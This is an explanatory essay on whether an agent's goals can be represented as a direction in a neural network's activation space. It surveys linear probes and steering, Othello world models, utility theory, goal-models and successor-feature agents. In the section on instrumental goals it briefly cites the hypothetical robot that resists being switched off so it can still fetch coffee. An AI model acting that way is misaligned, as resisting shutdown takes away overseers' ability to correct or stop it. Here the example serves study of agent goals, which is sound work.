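# Can an agent's goals be a direction in activation space?

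## Activations, directions, probes and steering

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside such networks, often treats these lists as points in a space and looks for directions that track some property, such as whether a text is cheerful or whether a game piece is on a given square. The method has a good record for properties of the input. Researchers have since applied it to agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of something, which raises an older question about what it is to have a goal. A program that heads for the exit of a maze has a goal in some sense, but it is much less obvious that the goal is located somewhere inside the program, or that it takes the form of a direction.

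### The linear picture

When a network processes an input, each unit in a layer takes a value, called its activation. The layer's activations, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. Activation space is the space of all the vectors the layer could produce, with one dimension per unit. It usually has many dimensions. Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 at each layer, and each layer computes a new vector for every word or word fragment the model processes. A direction in this space is a vector with its length ignored.

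The linear picture of such a vector takes one line:

h = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zM·aM

Here h is the activation. Each a is a fixed vector for one feature, a property of the input or situation that the network represents and uses. Each z is the strength of that feature on the current input, and is zero if the feature is absent. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. The strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways. For example, the network may need many layers to register that a sentence is sarcastic.

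M, the number of features, can be much larger than the number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it fitted in more of them at oblique angles. This causes interference, because an active feature also registers as slight activity in its neighbours when the layer is read. Rare features are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm.

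Suppose a layer stores M features, at most k of them are active at once, and a weighted sum of the layer's activations must recover each feature's strength to within a fixed error. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log M is enough, and that nearly as many are necessary. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the layer, as long as only a small number are active at once.

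A sparse autoencoder is one tool for finding which vectors a given network uses. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. A person or another model then has to work out what each entry stands for. The dictionaries are also far from complete. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic describes one with 13 million entries. It had entries for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, though the language model it came from could answer questions about individual street intersections there.

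### A hypothesis in two strengths

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks work this way. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak form, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all or the vast majority of features as directions. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. He warns that finding more examples of the weak form does little to establish the strong one.

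If the strong form were true, a network would represent whatever it represents about its goals as directions, which would nearly settle the question. But the strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak form leaves open whether any new feature is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weak form is also hard to refute, because a defender can reply that any feature that is not a direction was not one of the "some". The hypothesis has become more popular all the same, and the survey counts 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

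"Linear" is ambiguous in another way, which Olah discusses in the same Anthropic update. It can mean that each feature has one dimension, or that features combine by addition and a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets stronger. Something could fit the second definition and still need several dimensions. Olah thinks the second definition is more fundamental, and that is probably right for much interpretability work. But the first definition is the relevant one when asking whether goals can be *a direction*, because a direction has one dimension.

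### Reading and writing

Researchers in this field mainly use two operations, probing and steering. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained to predict a chosen quantity. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, records the activations they produce, fits the weights, and tests the probe on new inputs. To steer a network, the researcher adds a vector to its activations while it runs and watches whether its behaviour changes. A common choice of vector is the average activation on inputs that have a chosen property minus the average on inputs that lack it.

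A probe is a list of weights, one per dimension, so it is also a vector in activation space and has a direction. This direction can differ from the one you would add to steer the model, even in a layer with only two dimensions.

Let the first feature be "this text is about cats", with vector a1 = (1, 0), and the second "this text is happy", with vector a2 = (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat strength 2 and happiness strength 1 has the activation

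h = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

If a researcher reads the cat strength with the cat vector itself, by multiplying matching entries of h and a1 and adding the products, the result is 2.6. This is too high because happiness also contributes to the sum. A correct reading vector must give 1 on a1 and 0 on a2, and only (1, −0.75) does both. Applied to h, it gives 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2, the correct strength.

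The reading vector measures cat strength exactly, but using it for steering also changes happiness. Adding a1 to h raises the cat strength from 2 to 3 and leaves the happiness strength at 1. Adding the reading vector instead gives (3.6, 0.05), where the cat strength is about 3.56 and the happiness strength is about 0.06.

In this example the two cat vectors are 37 degrees apart. The gap widens as the features get closer together. If a2 were only 5 degrees from a1, the vector for reading cats would be 85 degrees from the vector for writing them. Garg and colleagues prove the general version. They start with many nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature. They add one long vector to all of them to get the writing vectors, and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to all the previous ones, to get the reading vectors. The long parts cancel out of every measurement, so reading still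 works, but each feature's reading and writing vectors are now almost perpendicular. This requires long vectors. If every vector must have a length close to 1, the reading and writing directions have to nearly coincide. In the 5-degree case, the reading vector is more than eleven times as long as the writing vector. The theorem shows what the geometry allows, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use it.

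They seem to. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studies two properties, the truthfulness of an answer and the sentiment of a review, in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. It compares directions ranging from the plain difference of averages to a version that corrects for how activations spread out within each group of texts. This correction plays the same role as the −0.75 above. If happiness varies a lot among both cat texts and other texts, a good detector of cats has to ignore variation along the happiness vector, so it tilts away from the difference of averages. To keep the comparison fair, the paper matches all directions on how much they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated sentences.

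The best detectors lay near the corrected end. They scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the plain difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, but how much it mattered in practice varied. The best probe moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the plain difference did for truthfulness, but about as much for sentiment.

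There is a similar result for values, which are closer to goals. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) studied four values relevant to questions about climate policy, including social justice. They compared probes that detect whether a question involves a value with steering vectors that make the model emphasise it. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.01 and 0.09. When they steered a smaller model with the probe directions, judges found more emphasis on the intended value in 55.5% of comparisons, against 55.2% for the ordinary steering vectors, where 50% would mean no effect. Both effects are small, but two nearly perpendicular vectors produced them about equally well, which does not support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the probe directions are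 "causally inert".

Even when a direction is used only to detect a property, it can be a mistake to call it *the* direction for that property. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found two vectors in Gemma 2-2B that each separated questions about real places and things from questions about invented ones almost without error, although the vectors were about 83 degrees apart. Adding one of them to the activations made the model fabricate more answers about invented entities. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, a single vector both detected the choice and reversed it.

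### Black and white, mine and yours

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal next moves in Othello, a two-player game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The training data contained only sequences of legal moves, not the board or the rules. Li and colleagues then tried to recover the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but probes that were small neural networks did well, which suggested that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

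Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared two ways of labelling board squares for linear probes, using the same activations from a network trained on Othello games. Probes for black, white and empty reached 62 to 75% accuracy depending on the layer. The low end of that range is no better than always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. Probes for "mine", "yours" and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player who moves next, ranged from 91% to over 99%.

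The activations contain the information about a disc's colour, but a linear probe cannot extract it because the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. If mine is +1 and yours is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of two numbers tracks the sign of their product. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies from an independent test. It also gives a reason for the network to favour the mine/yours format, since the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

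Nanda and colleagues also steered with their probes. They pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" vector for one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. In this case, at least, vectors trained to read the network's board state could also be used to change it. But late in the game, the network often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, so it probably also has another way to find them.

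Whether the board is linearly represented therefore depends on how the board is described. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that linearity depends on what one takes the features to be. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only if it specifies a model, a location in that model, a feature and a dataset. Each of these has misled people. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. In two language models, the relation between a country and its capital is linear, but researchers found no linear form for the relation between a company and its chief executive. Most of the mathematical theory covers only a network's last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure around the middle.

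They also ask researchers to specify which kind of claim they are making. The first kind is that the network forms a representation of the feature, meaning that some weighted sum of the activations at that location predicts the feature to within a stated error. The second is that the network uses the representation, meaning that changing it changes the output in the way a real change in the feature would. A probe can support only the first kind. In the Othello work, the probe's 99% accuracy was evidence that the network forms a representation of the board, but only the steering experiment showed that the network uses it.

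A claim that an agent's goal is a direction must also specify a model, a location, a dataset and a feature. The model and location are easy to name. The dataset is harder, because a probe needs examples in which the goal differs, and an agent that pursued the same thing in every recorded episode provides none. The feature is hardest, because "the agent's goal" could mean what the agent is after, its current state of wanting it, a signal of how good each option is by its current standards, or the sequence of steps it has planned. These need different labels, and the Othello case shows that one description of a thing can be a direction while a closely related one is not. Which of these four senses of "goal", if any, could be a direction?

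## What a goal is, and which definitions allow a direction

Suppose a woman wants to hear a concert across town. She might miss it, hear the second half, or hear all of it. Her goal could be the outcome she wants, her ranking of the three outcomes, a number for how good each one is, a picture of how the evening should go, or whatever assumption best predicts what she will do if her train breaks down. These are different kinds of mathematical object, and only some of them can be directions.

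### Targets and rankings

On the simplest account, a goal is a target, a state of the world (or a set of states) that the agent acts to bring about. Thermostats and guided rockets have goals in this sense. A target is a point or region in the space of possible states, not a direction. If the target is a doorway, the direction an agent has to move to reach it depends on where the agent is, even though the doorway stays in the same place. A network that tracks the doorway's location would normally need two numbers, one for each coordinate on the floor plan.

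A target also doesn't specify which other outcomes the agent would prefer if it couldn't reach the target. A preference ordering adds this by ranking all the outcomes from best to worst. *Values*, a summary page on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how to describe them), calls an ordering arguably the weakest representation of values. It adds that a system can move the world toward higher-ranked outcomes without storing the ranking anywhere.

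*Real Preferences Under Arbitrary Norms* (2025) studies ways to place voters and alternatives as points so that each voter ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest. It proves that m − 1 dimensions are enough for any collection of rankings of m alternatives, under ordinary distance and many other measures of distance. With three alternatives, for example, the points can be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Under ordinary distance, a voter at x is nearer to the first alternative than to the second exactly when x's first coordinate is larger than its second, and the same holds for the other pairs. Ranking the alternatives by distance from x therefore gives the same result as ranking them by x's coordinates, largest first. The six possible strict rankings divide the plane through the three points into six wedges of 60 degrees each, so many directions give the same ranking.

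A ranking is also not enough for an agent to decide what to do when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Suppose the train is certain to get the woman to the concert for the second half, while a taxi will get her there on time if the roads are clear and not at all if they are blocked. She ranks the whole concert above half, and half above none, but whether she should take the train or the taxi also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

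### From utilities to a direction

In the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when numbers can do this job. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached, and assumed four things:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
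- If it ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing the same third lottery into both A and B, in the same proportion, never changes which of them it prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome. The proof also shows how to find these numbers. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. For any outcome in between, we compare getting it for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome at which the agent finds the two options equally good. If the woman finds a one-in-three chance of the whole concert exactly as good as a guaranteed second half, her utilities are 0, 1/3 and 1, or (0, 1, 3) after multiplying by three.

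The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility raises the expected utility of every option equally, and multiplying by a positive number stretches all the gaps in proportion, so neither changes any choice. Two utility functions that agree on every lottery can differ only in these two ways. This means that (0, 1, 3) and (5, 7, 11) express the same goal, because doubling the first and adding 5 gives the second. Subtracting the mean from each gets rid of the arbitrary constant:

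(0, 1, 3) − 4/3 = (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3)

(5, 7, 11) − 23/3 = (−8/3, −2/3, 10/3)

The second result is twice the first, so the two vectors point the same way, and their lengths differ only because of the arbitrary multiplier. A utility function over n outcomes is therefore a direction in outcome space, which has one axis per outcome. An agent with the opposite preferences has the opposite direction. The only exception is an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. If its utilities are (2, 2, 2), subtracting the mean leaves (0, 0, 0), which has no direction.

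*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes the distinct goals over n outcomes as a sphere in (n − 1)-dimensional space, plus a point at the centre for indifference. With three outcomes, the sphere is a circle. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) uses the same geometry for moral theories, which also assign numbers to options. Theories that rate every option equally lie on one diagonal line. Subtracting the mean from any other theory's ratings moves it parallel to that line, to the point closest to the origin.

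A direction contains more information than a ranking. Another concertgoer, with utilities (0, 2, 3), ranks the three outcomes as the woman does, but their directions are 22 degrees apart. If the taxi has an even chance of arriving on time, its expected utility is 1.5 for both of them. The woman takes the taxi because the train is worth only 1 to her, and the other concertgoer takes the train because it is worth 2 to her.

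The angle of 22 degrees depends on the convention of removing the constant by setting the mean to zero. Skalse and colleagues instead set the value of one chosen outcome to zero. If missing the concert is zero for both people, the angle between their goals is 15 degrees. The choice of convention never changes whether two goals count as the same, but it can change how similar two different goals appear.

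Length stops being arbitrary when an agent has to trade one goal off against another. If the woman also wants a quiet evening, her overall utility is the sum of two vectors, and the sum points closer to the longer one. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord face this problem with a person unsure which moral theory is right. They propose scaling each theory so that its values have the same variance, which gives every theory the same length under ordinary distance. Under a different measure of distance, the same reasoning leads to equalising the gap between each theory's best and worst options instead. The two sets of preferences alone do not determine the relative length of the goals, so their directions are not enough to predict what an agent with both will do.

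The same mathematics works for agents that act over many steps. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each transition from one state to another by way of an action, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Skalse and colleagues split the value of a policy into two parts:

value = (how often the policy makes each transition) · (reward for each transition)

Both parts are vectors with one entry per transition, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A discount rate makes later transitions count for less. The first vector depends on the policy and the environment but not on the goal. The second, the reward vector, contains the goal and ranks policies by how far their vectors extend in its direction. The angle between two reward vectors, measured within the space of what policies can achieve, gives upper and lower bounds on how much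 an agent could lose by pursuing the wrong one.

More reward functions are equivalent in this setting. Suppose each state is assigned a number, and each transition adds a reward equal to the discounted number of the new state minus the number of the old one. Along any path these extra rewards cancel, apart from a constant set by the starting state. An agent that gets a bonus for entering the kitchen and loses it on leaving may seem at one moment to care about kitchens, but it ranks policies exactly as it would without the bonus.

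### Outcome space and activation space

This is a fact about preferences, and it holds whether the agent is a neural network, a person or a committee. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't imply that a network maps outcome space linearly into activation space.

A network that can pursue any goal on the three-outcome circle, depending on its instructions, could store the current goal as two numbers, the cosine and sine of the goal's angle. That would be a linear copy of outcome space, with a separate direction for each goal and opposite vectors for opposite goals. Or it could store the angle itself, a number from 0 to 360, as the strength of one feature. Then all goals would share one direction, and the nearly identical goals at 1 and 359 degrees would sit at opposite ends of it. Pushing the activations along this direction would change which goal the network had, not how strongly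 it pursued that goal. Later layers could turn either code into the same behaviour, so only experiments could show which code the network used, as with the Othello network.

Networks are also much too small to give every possible outcome its own dimension. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world combine into 1,048,576 outcomes, far more than the 2,304 dimensions of a layer in Gemma 2-2B. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, but only when few are active at once. That would not work here, because a typical utility function gives nearly every outcome a nonzero value, so with one feature per outcome nearly all the features would be active. A network can instead give each of the 20 facts a weight and add up the weights of the facts that hold. The goal is then a direction again, in a space with 20 axes. However, such a sum cannot express a wish for an umbrella only when it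 rains, unless the network has another feature for "umbrella and rain".

If the network represents each outcome as a point in activation space and ranks outcomes by how far they lie along a certain direction, the arrangement of the points limits which goals are possible. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) counts the rankings that directions can produce. In two dimensions, as the direction turns through a full circle, two neighbours in the ranking swap places whenever the direction is at right angles to the line joining them. Each pair swaps twice per turn, so n points have n(n − 1) possible rankings. For four outcomes that is 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings, and for ten it is 90 out of more than 3.6 million.

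With many dimensions and few outcomes, however, there is a direction that fits any given set of utilities, even a random one. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, this holds for up to 2,305 outcomes, as long as their activations have no special alignment. A linear probe can therefore always fit an agent's utilities for 500 outcomes, and the fit is evidence only if the probe also works on outcomes it was not trained on.

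### Beliefs times utilities

The expected utility of an option is a sum over outcomes:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome given option) × U(outcome)

P contains the agent's beliefs and U contains its goal. For the woman with utilities (0, 1, 3), a taxi with chance p of arriving on time is worth 3p and the train is worth 1, so she takes the taxi if p is above one third. The person with utilities (0, 2, 3) takes the taxi only if p is above two thirds.

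| Utilities | Believed chance that the taxi arrives | Taxi | Train | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 3) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | taxi |
| (0, 1, 3) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | train |
| (0, 2, 3) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | train |

The first two rows show one goal leading to different choices. In the last two, different goals lead to the same choice, so someone who sees a person board the train cannot tell whether she is pessimistic about traffic or content with half a concert. Watching more choices helps. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that consistent choices can reveal both a set of probabilities and a utility function, but he had to assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. Without that assumption, one can double the utilities in one state, halve its probability and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and every choice stays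 the same because choices depend only on the product of probability and utility.

Multiplying beliefs by utilities also affects whether expected utility can be represented linearly. While beliefs stay fixed, expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities, and while utilities stay fixed, it is a weighted sum of beliefs. When both vary, no weighted sum of the two can match their product, as with the colour of an Othello disc. A network could still compute the product in one layer and write the result along a direction in the next. That direction would hold an evaluative representation, a signal of how good an option is by the agent's current standards. The signal would fall whenever the traffic news got worse, even if what the woman wanted had not changed. A direction that tracks expected utility therefore doesn't represent the goal itself.

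### Goals as models of an ideal

The argument for a direction assumes that the agent has a utility function. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubts that this is the right description of intelligent agents. He proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The idea draws on predictive processing, a theory in which beliefs and goals are both models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do.

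Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A typical utility function scores every possible world by a few simple features, such as how much of each good a person consumes. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how the parts should fit together, but may have no idea how to score a bad cathedral, or whether to prefer a 30% chance of one design to a 60% chance of another. Ngo thinks asking for such scores misses the point, because great architects keep moving towards a single ideal and refuse to compromise.

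This challenges the derivation, most strongly at von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition. An architect who cannot compare two lotteries violates that condition, and her preferences then fit a range of utility functions and so a range of directions. The contrast between shallow and deep is less convincing, because von Neumann and Morgenstern allow any assignment of numbers to outcomes, including one that takes account of how every stone in a cathedral fits with the others. A reader's comment on the post explains the difference better by likening a utility function to a table of inputs and outputs, and a goal-model to the program that produces the table. Two agents could have the same utility function but quite different goal-models.

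The same comment suggests a practical advantage of the program. *Values* notes that an agent's utilities have to apply to states of its own world-model, and that learning can change the model until the old utilities no longer mean anything. Researchers in agent foundations call this an ontological crisis. If a person wants to please the gods and then stops believing in them, a table of how pleased the gods would be in each case becomes useless. An agent that also represents why pleasing the gods mattered may be able to work out what to want instead.

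Unlike utilities, goal-models let us describe how far things are from how they should be, and what it means to move towards a goal. If a network stored its beliefs and its ideal as two points in the same activation space, the difference between them would be a vector with a direction. But that vector would change whenever the world did, like the heading to the doorway. Ngo connects goal-models to Abram Demski's distinction between control and selection. A rocket in flight controls its path by constantly correcting its course, without needing to rate the different ways of missing. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to rely on course corrections, and first has to select among plans. Ngo suggests that even the standards for selecting may come from control, because people choose the plans that preserve their self-image.

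Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and admits that he does not know exactly what a world-model is. A second commenter offers a working example, the decision transformer. This is a network trained to predict what happens in recordings of, say, video games. A user then tells it to assume that the player wins, and it takes the action it predicts in that case. It contains no utility function and does not reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win, but it plays reasonably well. The assumed win enters as an input like any other and could well be a direction. It is a goal because of how the rest of the system uses it.

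### Goals as predictions

Goals can also be defined by behaviour. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One reads the rules and searches through possible moves for the best one. The other looks up each position in a large table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to any competent opponent. Shah concludes that an agent has a goal if one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

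The restriction to new circumstances matters, because without it every agent has a utility function. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), also by Shah, shows how to construct one. For any policy, the function assigns 1 to each action the policy would take in each possible history and 0 to every other action. The policy maximises this function, even if it belongs to a robot that only twitches. The twitching robot therefore has a direction in outcome space, provided the "outcomes" are complete histories that include its own actions. So fitting some utility direction is no evidence that an agent has a goal. The fit is informative only if the utilities apply to something simpler than complete histories, such as states of the world, and predict what the agent does next.

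Shah thinks "human well-being" should count as a goal and "follow exactly this policy" and "choose actions that start with the letter A" should not, but he admits that he has no general theory that separates them. Mathematically, a goal on this account is a short description that predicts a long list of behaviour. It does not have to correspond to anything inside the agent, and some philosophers hold that goals are never more than descriptions that observers apply. In the comments on the essay, one reader suggests that goal-directed behaviour went into creating the lookup table even if the table has no goal. The reply is that some goal did pick out the table's moves, but that this goal need not be inside the system.

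Even the searching program has nothing that obviously corresponds to a direction. Its rules define winning, and its code chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. Its goal depends on how the search uses the rules, so a computation may be a better candidate for that goal than any stored quantity. Still, Shah's account gives a useful test for networks. If adding a vector to the activations changes an agent's goal, the agent should pursue the new goal in situations unlike those from which researchers derived the vector, and should find new routes to it.

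### Representing a goal and having one

An agent can represent a goal without wanting it. For example, a detective can work out what a thief is after and act to stop the thief from getting it. An agent can also think about reward without seeking it. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* gives the example of someone who skips a sweet because they think eating it would reinforce a bad habit. Shah imagines a more extreme case, an agent whose excellent model of how to bring about various outcomes never affects what it does.

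The content of a goal is what the agent wants, such as the door being open. Wanting is one attitude to that content, but an agent can also expect or fear that the door is open. Philosophers call wanting, expecting and fearing propositional attitudes, and David Chalmers has proposed a programme for finding such attitudes in AI systems. A direction that is active whenever a network processes the idea of an open door might only track the content. To find a direction for wanting, a researcher would need examples where the content stays the same and the attitude changes.

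A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it expects it to lead to something else. For example, a student may want to read a textbook only because it will help them do machine-learning research. Shah mentions the well-known example of a robot that resists being switched off because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. The robot does not need to value its own survival to do this. An instrumental goal's value comes from multiplying beliefs by utilities, so a change of belief can eliminate the goal. If the woman learns that the orchestra is playing in the building next door, she stops wanting a taxi but still wants to hear the concert. If she was looking for a taxi in every recorded episode, a probe could not distinguish her goal of finding a taxi from her goal of hearing the concert.

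Philosophers also distinguish occurrent states, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, which a person can have while they are inactive. The woman still wants to hear the concert while she is absorbed in a phone call, though she may not be thinking about music at all. For a network, the distinction is roughly between activations and weights. Activations exist only while the network is processing something, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next and determine which activations each input produces. In the linear picture, a network could therefore be disposed to pursue a goal while every feature related to that goal has a strength of zero. A researcher who recorded its activations then would find no sign of the goal, even if it determined the network's behavior an hour later.

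## The view that preferences are encoded along one direction

Some artificial agents are designed so that their preferences form a direction. Language models were not designed this way, but experiments suggest that at least one of them rates its options along a single direction.

### Preferences as weights

DeepMind's *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* describes an agent that commutes to an office and buys coffee on the way. The agent keeps track of a few features of each route: its length, the quality of the coffee and the quality of the food. One route has length 4, three-star coffee and five-star food. The agent's preferences are a list of weights, one per feature. If it cares about distance 50% more than about coffee, and has already eaten, the weights are (−1.5, 1, 0) and the route is worth

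−1.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = −3.

When the agent is hungry, the weight on food rises to 1 and the same route is worth 2. Suppose another route has length 5, five-star coffee and one-star food. It is worth −2.5 after breakfast and −1.5 when the agent is hungry, so the agent takes this route after breakfast and the first route when hungry. Its choice changes even though the routes and its knowledge of them stay the same.

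Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out the same idea for agents that act over many steps. They write the reward for a state as

r(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) lists the features of the state and w lists the weights. For each action, the agent learns the successor features ψ, which are the discounted totals of each feature it can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, so the total reward is the same weighted sum of the totals, w · ψ. This is the split that Skalse and colleagues make between a policy and a goal, with a few features in place of one entry per transition.

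As with utilities, doubling w doubles the value of every action and leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the direction of w matters. If a layer of the agent's network outputs ψ, then w is a direction in that layer's activation space, and the dot product of w with the activations gives the value of an action, as in a linear probe.

Barreto and colleagues compare w to an animal's changing preferences for food and water as it gets hungry or thirsty. Changing w can also retarget an agent, which means giving it a different goal while leaving its skills intact. In DeepMind's example, an agent in a 10 × 10 grid learned one policy for collecting coffee and one for collecting food. Researchers then gave it a positive weight on coffee and a negative weight on food. It immediately collected coffee while avoiding food, although it had never learned to avoid anything. At each step, it chose the action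 that would be best if it afterwards followed the better of its two learned policies. The resulting behavior is at least as good as either learned policy, but it can miss routes that neither contains.

Someone has to supply the features for these agents or find a way to learn them. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021), the agent learns them while it explores without any reward. It learns a vector B for each combination of a state and an action, and a function F such that F · B approximates how much time the agent will spend in that combination in future, given where it is now and what it is pursuing. Touati and Ollivier set a goal by averaging the B vectors of the combinations the agent has visited, weighting each by its reward. The agent then takes the action with the highest F · z, where z is this average. To send the agent to one place while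 avoiding another, they subtract a multiple of the second place's B vector from the first's.

These forward-backward agents learned to navigate mazes, play Ms. Pac-Man from the screen and move a simulated robot arm. Each goal is a vector z. These vectors can be added and subtracted, and their length again doesn't affect the best policy. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an ideal F is the same for any two rewards that differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function also represents the same preferences after those two changes.

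However, Zheng and colleagues also prove that z needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action to work for every reward. A maze with 100 squares and four possible moves would need 400. With fewer dimensions, the agent's estimates for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Touati and Ollivier accept this limitation. Their agents needed only about 100 dimensions for navigation, but they treat any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. So an agent can store its goals as directions, but a vector of limited size can express only some goals.

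### Milk or coffee, but not both

Suppose an agent wants milk or coffee but not both, and its features are whether it has milk and whether it has coffee, each 0 or 1. No pair of weights on these features gives it this preference. The agent prefers coffee alone to nothing, so the weight on coffee must be positive. But it also prefers milk alone to both, so the same weight must be negative.

A third feature, the product of the other two, solves the problem. It is 1 only when the agent has both drinks, and it gets a weight of −2.

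| The agent has | Utility it should assign | Milk + coffee | Milk + coffee − 2 × (milk × coffee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| milk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| coffee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The preference is now the direction of (1, 1, −2) in a space with three axes. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the models of human preference that researchers use to analyse language model training. These models usually assume that utility is linear in some set of features, and if it is not linear in the obvious ones, one can add more.

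This makes the linear view flexible, but possibly empty. Barreto and colleagues point out that their formula fits any reward, because the reward itself could be one of the features. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, note that giving every state its own feature makes every reward linear. The claim that an agent's preferences are linear therefore has content only if it specifies features that the agent computes.

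Adding features also works less well when a preference concerns what happens over time. Suppose the agent gets milk at nine and coffee at ten. The product of "getting milk now" and "getting coffee now" is zero both times, so the penalty for having both never applies. The agent would need a feature such as "getting coffee after having had milk", which requires it to remember the milk.

Mertens and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a work schedule. Three employees take turns at three jobs that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day can injure someone immediately, and small doses can add up to an injury over a month. A successor-feature agent can account for the daily danger, because the harm from one day's dose can be a feature. It cannot in general account for the monthly danger, because that harm depends non-linearly on the total dose, and the agent only takes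 a weighted sum of each feature's total over time. *Successor Feature Representations*, a 2021 paper, partly relaxes the linear assumption. Its method predicts how often each combination of features will occur, not just each feature's total, which allows rewards that are non-linear in the features at each step.

### Measuring what a language model prefers

To look for a direction that encodes a language model's preferences, researchers first need numbers for how much the model likes different things. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues got these numbers by giving language models many pairs of options and recording which they chose. They then checked whether one utility function could account for the choices. The models' preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models.

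*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find out where preferences are represented in two models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Each model received two tasks at a time, in random order, and chose one to do. The 6,000 tasks included real requests from chatbot users, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests.

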